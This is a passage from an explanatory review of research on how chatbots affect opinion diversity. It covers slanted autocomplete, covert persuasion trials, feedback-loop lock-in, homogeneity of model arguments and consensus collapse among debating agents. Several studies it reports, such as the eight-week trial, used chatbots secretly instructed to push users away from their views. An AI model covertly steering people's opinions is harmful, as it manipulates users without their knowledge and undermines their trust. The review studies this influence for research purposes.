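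In 2026, the Cornell group behind the 2023 experiment published a larger follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that in the follow-up's first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group. The assistant influenced people more than a plain list of its arguments did, which suggests that new information was not the only cause. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions.

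In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their views weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views shifted. They warned some participants about the slant beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, who now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

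These experiments show that slanted assistance influences people, but it can do so without homogenising their opinions. If every user moved half a point in the same direction, the average stance would change but the variance would stay the same. Opinions become more alike only if people who start further from the chatbot's position move further towards it. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. In the 2023 experiment, participants who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so dissenters may resist more.

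A chatbot that repeats the most common opinion agrees with most of its users and contradicts the minority. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared these situations. After talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, 59 per cent of participants changed their opinion, against 33 per cent with a chatbot that reinforced their view and 31 per cent with a balanced one. With only 83 participants, the difference between the opposing and the reinforcing chatbot was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, people with minority viewpoints would change their minds more often than everyone else.

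People also defer to AI on matters unrelated to politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI program's answer. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed their own about a third of the time. This gives some idea of how much weight people may give a chatbot's view, although they are far less committed to a snap judgement about faces than to an opinion on the death penalty.

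### Weeks of use instead of one sitting

In those experiments, everyone who wrote with a slanted assistant was exposed to its opinion, because the researchers had set the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the topic. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's earlier position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the point moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much.

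The covert chatbot had few chances to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never heard its arguments. It had so little effect partly because a brief aside is weaker than a sustained argument. Its sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

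For the lock-in hypothesis, this means the weight users give a chatbot is probably small on subjects they don't raise themselves, though it could still be large on the questions they do ask. In an earlier test with the same participants, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that presented social media favourably shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is some evidence that the effects can last, as they must in a feedback loop that runs only once per model version.

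The trial measured the average change in participants' opinions, not the variety of those opinions, and the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions without retraining it on what participants wrote. Other trials over several days or weeks studied different outcomes. *Tailored to you* (2026), from Google DeepMind, had 992 people seek advice from a language model daily for five days and found that several changes in how they related to it came mainly from repeated exposure, not from personalisation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a 28-day trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, but studies people's preferences for emotional support.

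*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) tested whether people became more alike after coaching from an AI, and found little sign of it. Participants practised supporting someone in trouble and received feedback from the AI coach. Their later responses varied about as much as before, and about twice as much as those of language models in the same role. They sometimes borrowed short fragments of the coach's wording. However, the coaching taught a skill and did not promote a viewpoint.

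A direct test of lock-in would randomly assign people to a chatbot that learns from them or to one that does not, and track the diversity of their opinions through several rounds of retraining. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run such a trial. They suggest that outside researchers could approximate it with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### Keeping track of where evidence came from

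The most direct remedy for double counting is to count each observation once, however many people repeat it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to do this. They wrote sets of reports, some introducing a new observation and others only passing on an old one. They rewarded the models for leaving an estimate unchanged after a relayed report, and for adjusting it by the same amount after a new observation regardless of any earlier repetition.

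After eight relays of the same evidence, models with ordinary training on the task had drifted by about 1.0 to 1.1 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability of 50 per cent to roughly 73 to 75 per cent. The new training cut this drift by 89 to 91 per cent. The models still responded to new observations, so they had not reduced the drift by ignoring all reports. The improvement carried over to a simulated loop in which users repeated the model's claims more often when it was more confident.

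Huang and colleagues told the models which reports were relays, but a real chatbot seldom has that information. When a user writes that a pesticide kills bees, the message doesn't show whether the user saw dead bees or read an earlier answer from the chatbot. A developer could ask users, or give more weight to messages that describe first-hand experience, but people often forget where they picked up an opinion. The training also addresses only the chatbot's part of the error. Users would still have to discount an answer that partly consists of their own views. Warnings failed in the writing experiments, which suggests that telling users about this may not be enough.

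Developers could also slow the loop down. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model an AI system that learns from the beliefs of a population and reports a summary back to it. The summary $a$ changes according to

$$a_{t+1}=\rho\,a_t+(1-\rho)\,m_t ,$$

where $m_t$ is a weighted average of people's current beliefs, and a higher $\rho$ means slower updating. The population consists of a majority and a minority who talk mostly among themselves. Everyone ends up with the same belief whether or not the AI exists, so no remedy in this model can preserve disagreement. A remedy can only change how much the minority's information contributes to the shared belief.

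The minority's information gets too little weight even without AI. Suppose the minority makes up 20 per cent of the population, and people are three times as likely to link to a member of their own group as to an outsider. The model then gives the minority's information a weight of only 12 per cent in the final belief, or 8 per cent if links within a group are ten times as likely. An AI that updates quickly learns from beliefs that already contain this distortion and feeds it back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that with fast updating, essentially no single choice of training weights improves on having no AI under all the conditions they consider, while some choices do if updating is slow enough.

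In the model, giving the minority extra weight in the training data helps only at middling levels of segregation, and the proof covers only people who rely lightly on the AI. The extra weight overcorrects in a well-mixed population, and the feedback loop amplifies it in a very segregated one. Systems that each learn about one topic, from people with first-hand knowledge of it, do better and improve learning on every topic. Replacing them with a single system worsens learning on at least one topic. These results are theorems about accuracy in a simplified population, so they have little bearing on questions without a right answer.

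Another option is to give each user a separate chatbot. Qiu and colleagues object that this would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But their own condition makes lock-in harder with one user and one chatbot. Lock-in then requires $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ to exceed 1, so at least one of them has to trust the other more than itself. Separate chatbots would also keep one user's errors from spreading to other users.

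Chatbots could diverge if their users divide by political camp. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. They trained pairs of identical models on simulated user feedback. In each pair, one model received 90 per cent of its feedback from one party, and the other received 90 per cent from the opposing party. On new questions that divide the parties, the two models gave different answers between 12 and 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model family.

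When Törnberg and colleagues pooled the feedback in a smaller test, disagreement between the twin chatbots fell from 32 to 4 per cent. Pooling therefore prevents the split by putting everyone back into one loop with one chatbot. Separate feedback preserves two positions, but a view rare in both parties would be in the minority among each chatbot's users, so two loops would work against it instead of one.

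## Different chatbots answering the same public debates

A user who finds one chatbot's answer narrow can ask another company's chatbot, but this helps only if the second chatbot leaves out different things from the first. A second answer adds little in an algorithmic monoculture, where many people rely on the same system or on systems that behave alike.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests. When 25 of them each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the 1,250 answers formed just two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study had no human baseline, so nobody knows how many clusters the same number of human metaphors would form. Answers to one request also share a topic and often a length and tone, whoever writes them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* allows for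 this by comparing a model's resemblance to other models with its resemblance to itself:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}} .$$

Here $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between different models' answers to the same prompt, $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the distance between one model's repeated answers to that prompt, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between random pairs of texts. If $N$ is 1, asking another company's chatbot adds no more variety than asking the same one again. If $N$ is 0, the models' answers are as far apart as random texts. This measure doesn't show what people would have written either.

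### Arguments in 195 debates

Kim and colleagues, whose study the cleanliness example came from, did compare models with people. They collected 1,039 essays from 195 debates in the New York Times series Room for Debate, and 448 longer essays from 61 forums in the Boston Review. They then had models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and MiniMax write 23,381 essays on the same questions. In some prompts they gave only the question, in some they requested a set of essays as different from one another as possible, and in others they described a human contributor's main argument, background and tone for the model to adopt.

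Another model extracted the main argument of each essay and judged how far each pair of arguments from the same debate overlapped. An argument is unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlaps with it. An argument in a large group has more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated the share of unique arguments to expect in samples of equal size $m$, which was five at most for main arguments:

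$$U_m(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\binom{|G|-1-d_i}{m-1}\Big/\binom{|G|-1}{m-1} ,$$

where $d_i$ is the number of matches that argument $i$ has in group $G$. For example, two of the nine writers on cleanliness defended basic hygiene but not the pursuit of sterility. If a random sample of five includes one of them, it leaves out the other half the time, so each of their arguments counts as half unique.

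| | Human writers | Models given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting reasons, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Essays that take a strong stance, New York Times | 76.1% | 63.4% |

In the New York Times debates, 77 per cent of the models' arguments overlapped with something a human contributor had argued. On Silicon Valley's growing influence in Washington, all five models argued that it modernises government services but threatens democratic accountability, and each began the argument with "While". One human contributor argued that the technology industry's lack of demographic diversity gives it blind spots, and another doubted the case for expanding a visa programme for skilled workers. No model made either point, even when asked for variety.

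The figures for supporting reasons come from 16 debates in which several people and all five models made the same main argument. People tended to cite particular cases, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, while the models more often referred to unnamed research or general principles. The size of the gap in uniqueness depends on how alike two reasons must be to count as the same. When Kim and colleagues counted only equivalent reasons as matches, 94.9 per cent of the human reasons were unique, compared with 60.6 per cent of the models'.

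Models also reused reasons across opposing sides. In 26 debates with two clear sides, model essays on opposite sides shared 12.7 per cent of their reasons, compared with 6.5 per cent for human essays. A reader comparing chatbot essays for and against a proposal may therefore find less difference between them than between opposing human essays.

### Invited writers and typical answers

The gap between 65.3 and 3.4 per cent probably overstates the difference between humans and models. Kim and colleagues sampled several essays from each model but kept only one representative main argument per model, whereas they counted every human essay. Suppose each of five models makes the same popular argument 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise makes a rare one that no other model uses. The five representative arguments would be identical, so none would be unique. If one random essay were taken from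 each model instead, about 42 per cent of the arguments would be unique. The 3.4 per cent figure is good evidence that models from different companies most often make the same argument, but it doesn't show how often they make other arguments.

Editors had invited the human writers, and an editor who wants a lively debate looks for people who will disagree, so the writers were not a random sample of the public. Suppose 60 per cent of the public hold one view, 30 per cent a second and 10 per cent a third. If an editor invites one person from each camp, all three arguments are unique. If five people were drawn at random, only about 15 per cent of their arguments would be unique.

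An argument that only one contributor made may not be rare in the population. The average New York Times debate had about five writers. If 20 per cent of the public held a view, exactly one of five randomly chosen people would hold it 41 per cent of the time.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues took their reference viewpoints from a representative sample of 1,208 Americans. On 60 questions, the answers of eight models represented on average between 35 and 41 per cent of the participants' viewpoints. These figures are for single answers, and a single essay by a person would probably leave out most viewpoints too. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, by Mundada, Surana and colleagues, takes its reference viewpoints from ordinary online discussions. No reference is neutral, because each depends, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, on who proposed the viewpoints and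 who judged them defensible.

Kim and colleagues also relied on a model to judge overlap. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that leading models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a discussion and misread concessions, which are common in hedged essays. However, when two of Kim's team checked 100 pairs of arguments by hand, the model's judgements of whether the arguments substantially overlapped matched each researcher's 93 per cent of the time. Memorised debates are also unlikely to explain the result. In the six most recent Boston Review forums, some of which appeared after the models' training data ended, 84.0 per cent of human arguments and 35.6 per cent of the models' were unique.

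### Asking for variety, and asking several models

A published argument that no model produces is missing from the models' output, regardless of how the editors chose their contributors. Kim and colleagues therefore also measured a form of coverage called recovery, the share of distinct human arguments that appear in at least one generated essay.

The models produced more varied arguments when asked for variety. Within a single model's essays on a debate, between 45 per cent (GPT) and 82 per cent (Gemini) of the main arguments were unique. But a typical model recovered only 50 to 55 per cent of the human arguments, and between 40 and 52 per cent of each model's arguments matched none of the human writers' arguments. Some of these may be views that five contributors happened to leave out, and others may have no supporters at all. In the Silicon Valley debate, all five models added the argument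 that the movement of technology workers into government is a necessary corrective.

Pooling the five models' varied essays raised the share of human arguments recovered to 73.9 per cent. If each model had independently recovered a random half of the arguments, the five together would have recovered about 97 per cent. The shortfall arises because the models tend to miss the same arguments. Together they recovered 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8 per cent of one-off arguments. These figures imply that about four-fifths of the human arguments were one-off, including nearly all of those missing from the pool. The missing arguments were often specific proposals, such as raising entrance fees at national parks to reduce crowding and pay for maintenance.

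Yang and colleagues found similarly diminishing returns with five smaller models on creative tasks, including Harry Potter fan fiction. Each added model covered few human responses that the earlier ones had missed, and all five together covered less than one human sample of fixed size. The models fell furthest behind on unusual responses, and in the fan fiction they more often missed passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

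More elaborate prompts can help. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* had models write book reviews in the voices of different personas, and Gemini 2.5 then covered 98 per cent of the topics in human reviews. However, a single mention counted as coverage, and two reviewers can mention the same topic, such as a book's ending, but disagree about it. When Peter and colleagues asked four commercial models to brainstorm very different climate solutions before choosing one, the models defaulted to renewable energy less often. Most prompts still led to few or no mentions of alternative economic systems, and clean transport appeared less often.

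Prompting also fails where a model won't argue for a position. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited were unwilling or unable to present arguments for authoritarian positions, or for views that combine free-market economics with social liberalism. Developers can change this. For example, the range of positions that Meta's Llama models would defend grew from version 2 to version 4. But even when a model will argue for several positions, most people don't ask for more than one answer.

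### Evaluators that prefer common arguments

Developers use automated evaluators to score answers during training and testing. Some are reward models fitted to human ratings, and others are language models instructed to grade. Kim and colleagues tested six evaluators on 102 debates that contained both common and unique arguments. All six tended to score the common ones higher. Among human essays, the common arguments scored higher in 59 to 75 per cent of debates, depending on the evaluator. Only the 59 per cent result, from an evaluator of creative writing, was not statistically significant.

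This preference could create a feedback loop. If developers train a model on such scores, it learns to use common arguments more often, and preference training can turn a modest preference into a large one. People then publish text they drafted with the model, and developers who use similar evaluators to select training text from the web would favour the common arguments again. They might also favour generated text over human text. When a person and a model had made the same main argument, both reward models scored the model's essay higher in every debate.

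Kim and colleagues tested the evaluators without training new models on their scores, so nobody has measured how strong this loop would be. Evaluators may also favour common arguments partly on merit, since an argument that several people reach independently may be a good one. Among human essays, the evaluator that graded argument quality favoured common arguments in 62 per cent of debates. But a score doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from familiarity, so training on it would reinforce both.

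### Seventy million claims

Wright and colleagues counted claims about the world instead of arguments. They asked 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, about 155 topics in 200 different wordings. Most topics were people or events from 12 countries, and some were general, such as nuclear weapons and free speech. A language model broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a second program grouped claims that implied each other. To compare models fairly, the researchers reduced the samples until each captured a similar proportion of what its model would say on the topic. They then calculated Hill–Shannon diversity.

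Diversity generally rose over the three years in all four model families except Qwen. GPT-5 produced more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o. But every model was less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. The search results contained 3,110 effective claims per topic on average, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The researchers searched only for each topic's name, so they call this a weak baseline and consider the measured gap a lower bound. Search was 18.7 per cent more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16 per cent less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly reports that GPT-5 was at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google.

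Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small models produced about 219 more effective claims per topic and large models about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves. Another possibility is that small models score higher because they make more mistakes. The index counts an invented claim the same as a true one, and the study did not measure accuracy.

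Retrieval, in which a model receives passages from a search before it answers, added about 657 effective claims to a baseline of 940. The gain was larger for general topics and for those from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. In searches run from the United States, countries with more varied results gained more, with a correlation of 0.73. The benefit of retrieval thus depends on the variety of its sources, and it could be lost if generated text fills the web.

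Wright and colleagues also compared the claims the models made without retrieval with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims matched the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and didn't match the local-language articles significantly more for any country. Because the prompts were in English, this doesn't show what people would get if they asked in their own language. But it means someone who asks in English about another country's history is more likely to receive the account English speakers have written.

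### Why both findings can hold

Texts can make very different factual claims and still share the same main argument. Ten essays on cleanliness could each cite a different medical finding and all conclude that people should wash their hands and worry less. Kim and colleagues' results also describe models at one point in time, so they don't conflict with a rise in diversity over the preceding years.

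The studies also compare different things. Wright and colleagues measured each model separately, across many wordings of a prompt. This does not show whether the models differ from one another, because five models could all make the same 2,600 distinct claims about a topic. Kim and colleagues gave all the models the same question and looked for overlap between their answers, which is the more relevant test for a user who wants a second opinion.

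The upward trend depends on the measure. When Wright and colleagues used the average similarity between whole answers, as *Artificial Hivemind* does, most of the improvement disappeared. They reasonably consider that measure too crude, since it gives a similarity of 0.94 to two sentences that differ only in whether Claude Shannon is the father of information theory. Even on their better measure, a rising number of claims does not show that rare positions survived, because Hill–Shannon diversity can rise while a minority viewpoint disappears. In both studies, current models offered less variety than the human-written sources they were compared with.

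### People who write with chatbots

Similarity between chatbots matters more if it carries over into people's own work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and found a small but significant increase in similarity, which was larger in tasks that restricted the range of suitable ideas. In a conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the increase was 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unassisted work about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes the researchers as saying that the effect also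 appears outside the laboratory.

People therefore seem to keep much of their own variety when they work with a chatbot, and the gap between human and model essays would poorly predict how much public debate will narrow. But most people don't write political essays as a creativity exercise, and someone who accepts a chatbot's first draft may contribute less of their own.

Writing style can become more uniform even when the writer supplies all the ideas. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts. After the release of ChatGPT, the complexity of Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts varied less from text to text than the earlier trend would predict. When models polished older human texts, the variance of complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent in the statistically significant cases. Software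 that inferred an author's politics from the text also became less accurate and more often classified Republicans as Democrats.

Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting preserved the core content, with 87 per cent of rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original. The Shannon example shows why a high score is weak evidence that a writer's position survived, although it used a different embedding model. A rewrite that softened a firm objection into a mild reservation could score almost as high.

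### Training models for variety

Developers can try to build variety into the models so that users needn't ask for it. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which merges the answers of models for different communities, improved the coverage of values by up to 50.3 per cent, but someone has to decide which communities get a model. The single model in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* avoids that choice, but it was tested on a 60-question benchmark with a prompt adjusted to suit answers with several perspectives, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of models tested under the original prompt.

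Specialised models are another option. In Peter and colleagues' climate tests, ClimateGPT, a model trained to answer questions about climate change, offered a range of solutions closer to the base models' range than the leading commercial models did. It still favoured some topics and neglected others, and it doesn't help people who ask a general chatbot about climate policy unless that chatbot consults it.

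Whichever method developers use, they have to judge whether the new model is better than the old one. If they rely on evaluators like the six that Kim and colleagues tested, a model that makes unusual arguments will tend to score worse than one that repeats common ones.

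## Groups of AI agents that discuss contested questions and propose ideas

The chatbots in those comparisons never read one another's answers, but in many newer systems agents do. They debate a question, form panels that grade other models' work, or stand in for the public in simulated surveys. A group is useful for these purposes only if its members hold different views, because 25 agents that all end up with the same stance provide no more information than one.

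### The same agents in a group and alone

Fadel and colleagues measured how much of this variety a discussion removes. They had groups of 25 agents discuss one of their four political and moral questions for ten rounds. Each agent received a role, such as nurse, accountant or factory worker, and a starting stance, with twelve agents on each side and one neutral. The prompts also told 13 of the agents that, like people, they tend to believe information that supports their views. Unlike members of a committed minority, these agents could still change sides. In each run, one small open model (Llama, Mistral or Qwen, with 7 to 8 billion parameters) wrote the messages for all 25 agents.

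In the first round, each agent defended its assigned stance in two or three sentences. From the second round on, it read its own previous message and those of its neighbours in a network, then gave its view again. Agents saw one another's reasoning but no names, roles or stance labels. In the fully connected network, each agent read messages from all 24 others. In the small-world network, the agents were arranged in a ring and each read messages from roughly six others, mostly those nearby, with a few links across the ring. The community network split the agents into groups of 13 and 12, with many links inside each group and few between them.

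In the solo runs, the same agents continued from the same first-round messages but read only their own previous message. Any systematic difference that later emerged between groups and solo agents therefore came from reading other agents' messages. Fadel and colleagues ran every combination of three models, four questions and three random seeds, which gave 36 solo runs and 108 group runs. Stance variance started at 0.573 on average.

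| | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss | Runs with less variance than the solo reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.324 | 44% | |
| Small-world network | 0.165 | 70% | 31 of 36 |
| Community network | 0.097 | 82% | 33 of 36 |
| Fully connected network | 0.075 | 86% | 34 of 36 |

Of the 108 groups, 98 ended with less variance than the same agents alone. In 53 groups, every agent that still held a stance was on the same side by the last round, and 21 of these groups were unanimous. In these 53 groups, the side that disappeared had started with about half the agents.

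The average distance from neutral, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in the groups and fell to 0.60 among the solo agents. All 21 unanimous groups ended either strongly for or strongly against. A balanced group would have ended near neutral if its members had simply averaged the views around them.

About 20 of the 36 groups ended on one side in each of the fully connected and community networks, compared with 12 in the small-world network. The number of neighbours can't fully explain this difference, because agents in the community network had only slightly more neighbours than those in the small-world network. The only statistically significant difference in variance was between the fully connected and small-world networks. It lost its significance when Fadel and colleagues used the agents' self-declared stances, so they do not claim that network structure had an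 effect.

### How much of the loss comes from discussion

Variance fell from 0.573 to an average of 0.113 when the agents discussed in groups. It also fell to 0.324 in the solo runs, where agents read nobody else, so about 54 per cent of the groups' loss would have happened without any discussion. According to Fadel and colleagues, only a change to the model can repair that part of the loss.

That may be too pessimistic. Almost all of the solo loss occurred between the first and second rounds, and only the first-round prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance. Some agents may have returned to their model's usual, milder tone. Repeating the instruction in later rounds might have prevented part of the loss without changing the model, but Fadel and colleagues did not test this.

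Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, where five agents disagreed about the answers to exam questions that had right answers. When agents reconsidered without information about the others, they changed their answers in 37 per cent of cases. In 29.3 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same under this control, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Counting every change as conformity would have greatly exaggerated the group's influence, and some of the switches corrected wrong answers.

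The solo agents' variance stayed level after the second round, while the groups' variance kept falling, although 62 to 69 per cent of the groups' total fall had already happened by then. Fadel and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's judgement before it reads any other agent's, and treating later messages as arguments rather than votes.

### Three remedies that bought about one round

Fadel and colleagues tested three changes to the prompts and the handling of messages, each in another 108 runs. Private Anchor gives every agent a private reply, which no other agent reads, alongside its public message. The software also keeps a hidden reference point for the agent, the anchor:

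$$A = \alpha\, y + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{q} .$$

Here $y$ is the agent's private stance, $\bar{q}$ is the average public stance of its neighbours, and $\alpha$, which ranges from 0.75 to 0.95, is how much the agent should trust itself. A second model compares the agent's next private reply with the anchor. The software updates the anchor if the reply gives a reason for the change, but not if the agent merely followed the group. When at least a quarter of an agent's neighbours shift in one direction merely by following the group, $\alpha$ rises to its maximum. The prompt for the public message includes $\alpha$ as a percentage and an instruction for the agent to rely on its own view.

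Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate uses software to edit the messages agents read. The software removes names, merges nearly identical messages, sorts the rest by side and adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason. If a side has shrunk to 30 per cent or less of both the agent's neighbours and the whole group, the software brings back recent messages that the neighbours wrote in support of that side. The agent then answers twice, once with the arguments for the proposal first and once with those against first. Its stance changes only if both answers move in the same direction, and then only by the smaller amount. For example, an agent that is moderately for a proposal moves one step, to leaning for, if one answer is leaning for and the other is neutral. If one answer is still moderately for, the agent does not move. An agent that keeps the same stance for two rounds receives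 a devil's-advocate argument against that stance.

Role-Grounding Reasoning changes only the prompt. Each agent first writes a sentence about the everyday concerns of its role and must then reason from it. An agent playing a nurse, for instance, might mention what heat does to patients. Under this prompt, agreement among the other agents does not count as a reason.

| | Variance after ten rounds | Average round by which variance had halved | Groups that ended on one side |
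|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.113 | 2.84 | 53 |
| Private Anchor (public messages) | 0.179 | 3.88 | 46 |
| Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate | 0.226 | 3.95 | 5 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 3.64 | 47 |

The average halving round covers only the runs in which variance halved, and the last column leaves out runs that kept at least as much variance as their solo reference. All three remedies preserved some variance but delayed halving by only about one round. By round ten, variance had halved in 84 to 91 of the 108 runs with a remedy, compared with 105 without one.

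The private replies in Private Anchor lost half their variance as early as the messages did in groups with no remedy. This suggests that the agents withheld little dissent from their public messages. Agents do withhold dissent in other settings, and *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that instructions affect how often they do.

For minority viewpoints, the last column matters more than the delay. Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate reduced the number of one-sided groups from 53 to 5, so the smaller side usually kept some members even though the variance still fell. But in half of all runs with this remedy, the smaller side had at most six of the 25 agents left. The surviving positions were also milder, with the median distance from neutral falling from 1.00 to 0.54 in groups that would otherwise have been unanimous.

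The method itself may explain part of this success. Requiring two answers to agree before a stance can change makes agents slower to respond to any argument, good or bad, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the arguments. They also chose the 30 per cent threshold using the same runs, because it preserved a minority side when lower thresholds did not.

With Role-Grounding Reasoning, a simple classifier could identify an agent's role from its text 74 per cent of the time after ten rounds, compared with 18 per cent without the remedy. But the runs in which roles became easier to recognise did not reliably keep more variance, so agents can sound like people in different roles, such as a nurse and an accountant, while taking the same position.

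### Exaggerated scores and small models

Another model, Gemma, scored all the stances. One of the researchers labelled 1,473 messages by hand and matched Gemma's score exactly on 62 per cent of them, and to within one step on the seven-point scale on 93 per cent. When the two differed, Gemma's label was usually the more extreme, which could exaggerate how extreme the groups became. This bias cannot easily explain why groups differed from solo agents, since Gemma scored both. The agents' own declared stances also varied less than the solo reference in 98 of the 108 groups.

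The scorer is a bigger problem for two of the remedies, Private Anchor and Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate. Both use Gemma's scores to decide what agents see or whether their stances change, so scoring errors affect the discussion as well as the measurement of its result. Role-Grounding Reasoning does not have this problem.

The most obvious limitation is that the models were small. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used newer and larger ones, including three versions of GPT-5.6, in committees of two or three that debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Members ended with the option they had first chosen in 92 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the committee. Instructions changed the tone far more than the positions. Under friendly instructions, between 71 and 96 per cent of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker,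 compared with 10 to 19 per cent under hostile ones.

Qian's result could mean that newer models resist group pressure, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Qian's committees were smaller, so each agent had one or two partners rather than 24. Their members also started from their own answers, whereas the 25 agents had to defend positions that their model might never have chosen. Copies of one model may well give the same first answer, which leaves little disagreement for a discussion to remove. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that apparent convergence may only align positions that were never far apart, so researchers need to measure diversity separately.

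In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined larger models with assigned stances. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 disputes from the news, and broke the background of each into short factual statements. Every agent received some of these facts and a starting answer of yes or no. After each of three rounds, a model checked which facts, especially those that could change how someone judged the issue, still appeared anywhere in the agents' messages.

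As the agents' stances converged, their messages also lost facts. In the worst case, GPT-4.1 agents discussing news disputes lost 72 per cent of the critical facts. Groups of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents lost between 22 and 38 per cent. In a discussion of universal basic income, the agents began with specific evidence and conditions and ended with a general consensus that left them out. Such details can distinguish an unusual position from a common one. Someone who supports a basic income only if it replaces particular benefits looks like any other supporter once that condition is left out.

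Agents also tended to end up close to the answer their model favoured from the start. This may help to explain the one-sided groups in the 25-agent experiment, although Fadel and colleagues did not measure their models' own positions. The 72 per cent figure also needs to be compared with results from an agent working alone, because an agent that rewrites its own message three times would probably drop facts even without other agents in the discussion.

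Dense communication did not make the loss of facts worse. Wan and colleagues compared dense groups, in which every agent read all the others, with chains and branching trees of agents. Dense GPT-4.1 groups kept more critical facts than the other structures; on the moral dilemmas, they kept 47 per cent compared with about 36 per cent. The structure hardly mattered for the other two models. A dense network may preserve evidence better, even if it makes agents' stances converge faster.

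### Research proposals from junior peers and experts

Groups that each settle on one side can still preserve variety overall if they settle on different sides, so variety across groups is a separate question from variety within them. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied variety across groups in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using research proposals in machine learning. Each group of agents discussed one of 20 topics and then wrote a single proposal together. Each type of group held 50 discussions per topic, producing 1,000 proposals. In the main experiments, all the agents ran on the model DeepSeek-V3.

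The groups differed in the roles the prompts gave their members. Chen and colleagues measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score. They also had DeepSeek-V3 rate 60 sampled proposals from each type of group on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Group | Vendi score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior peers | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Senior leader with junior members | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
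| Several levels of seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
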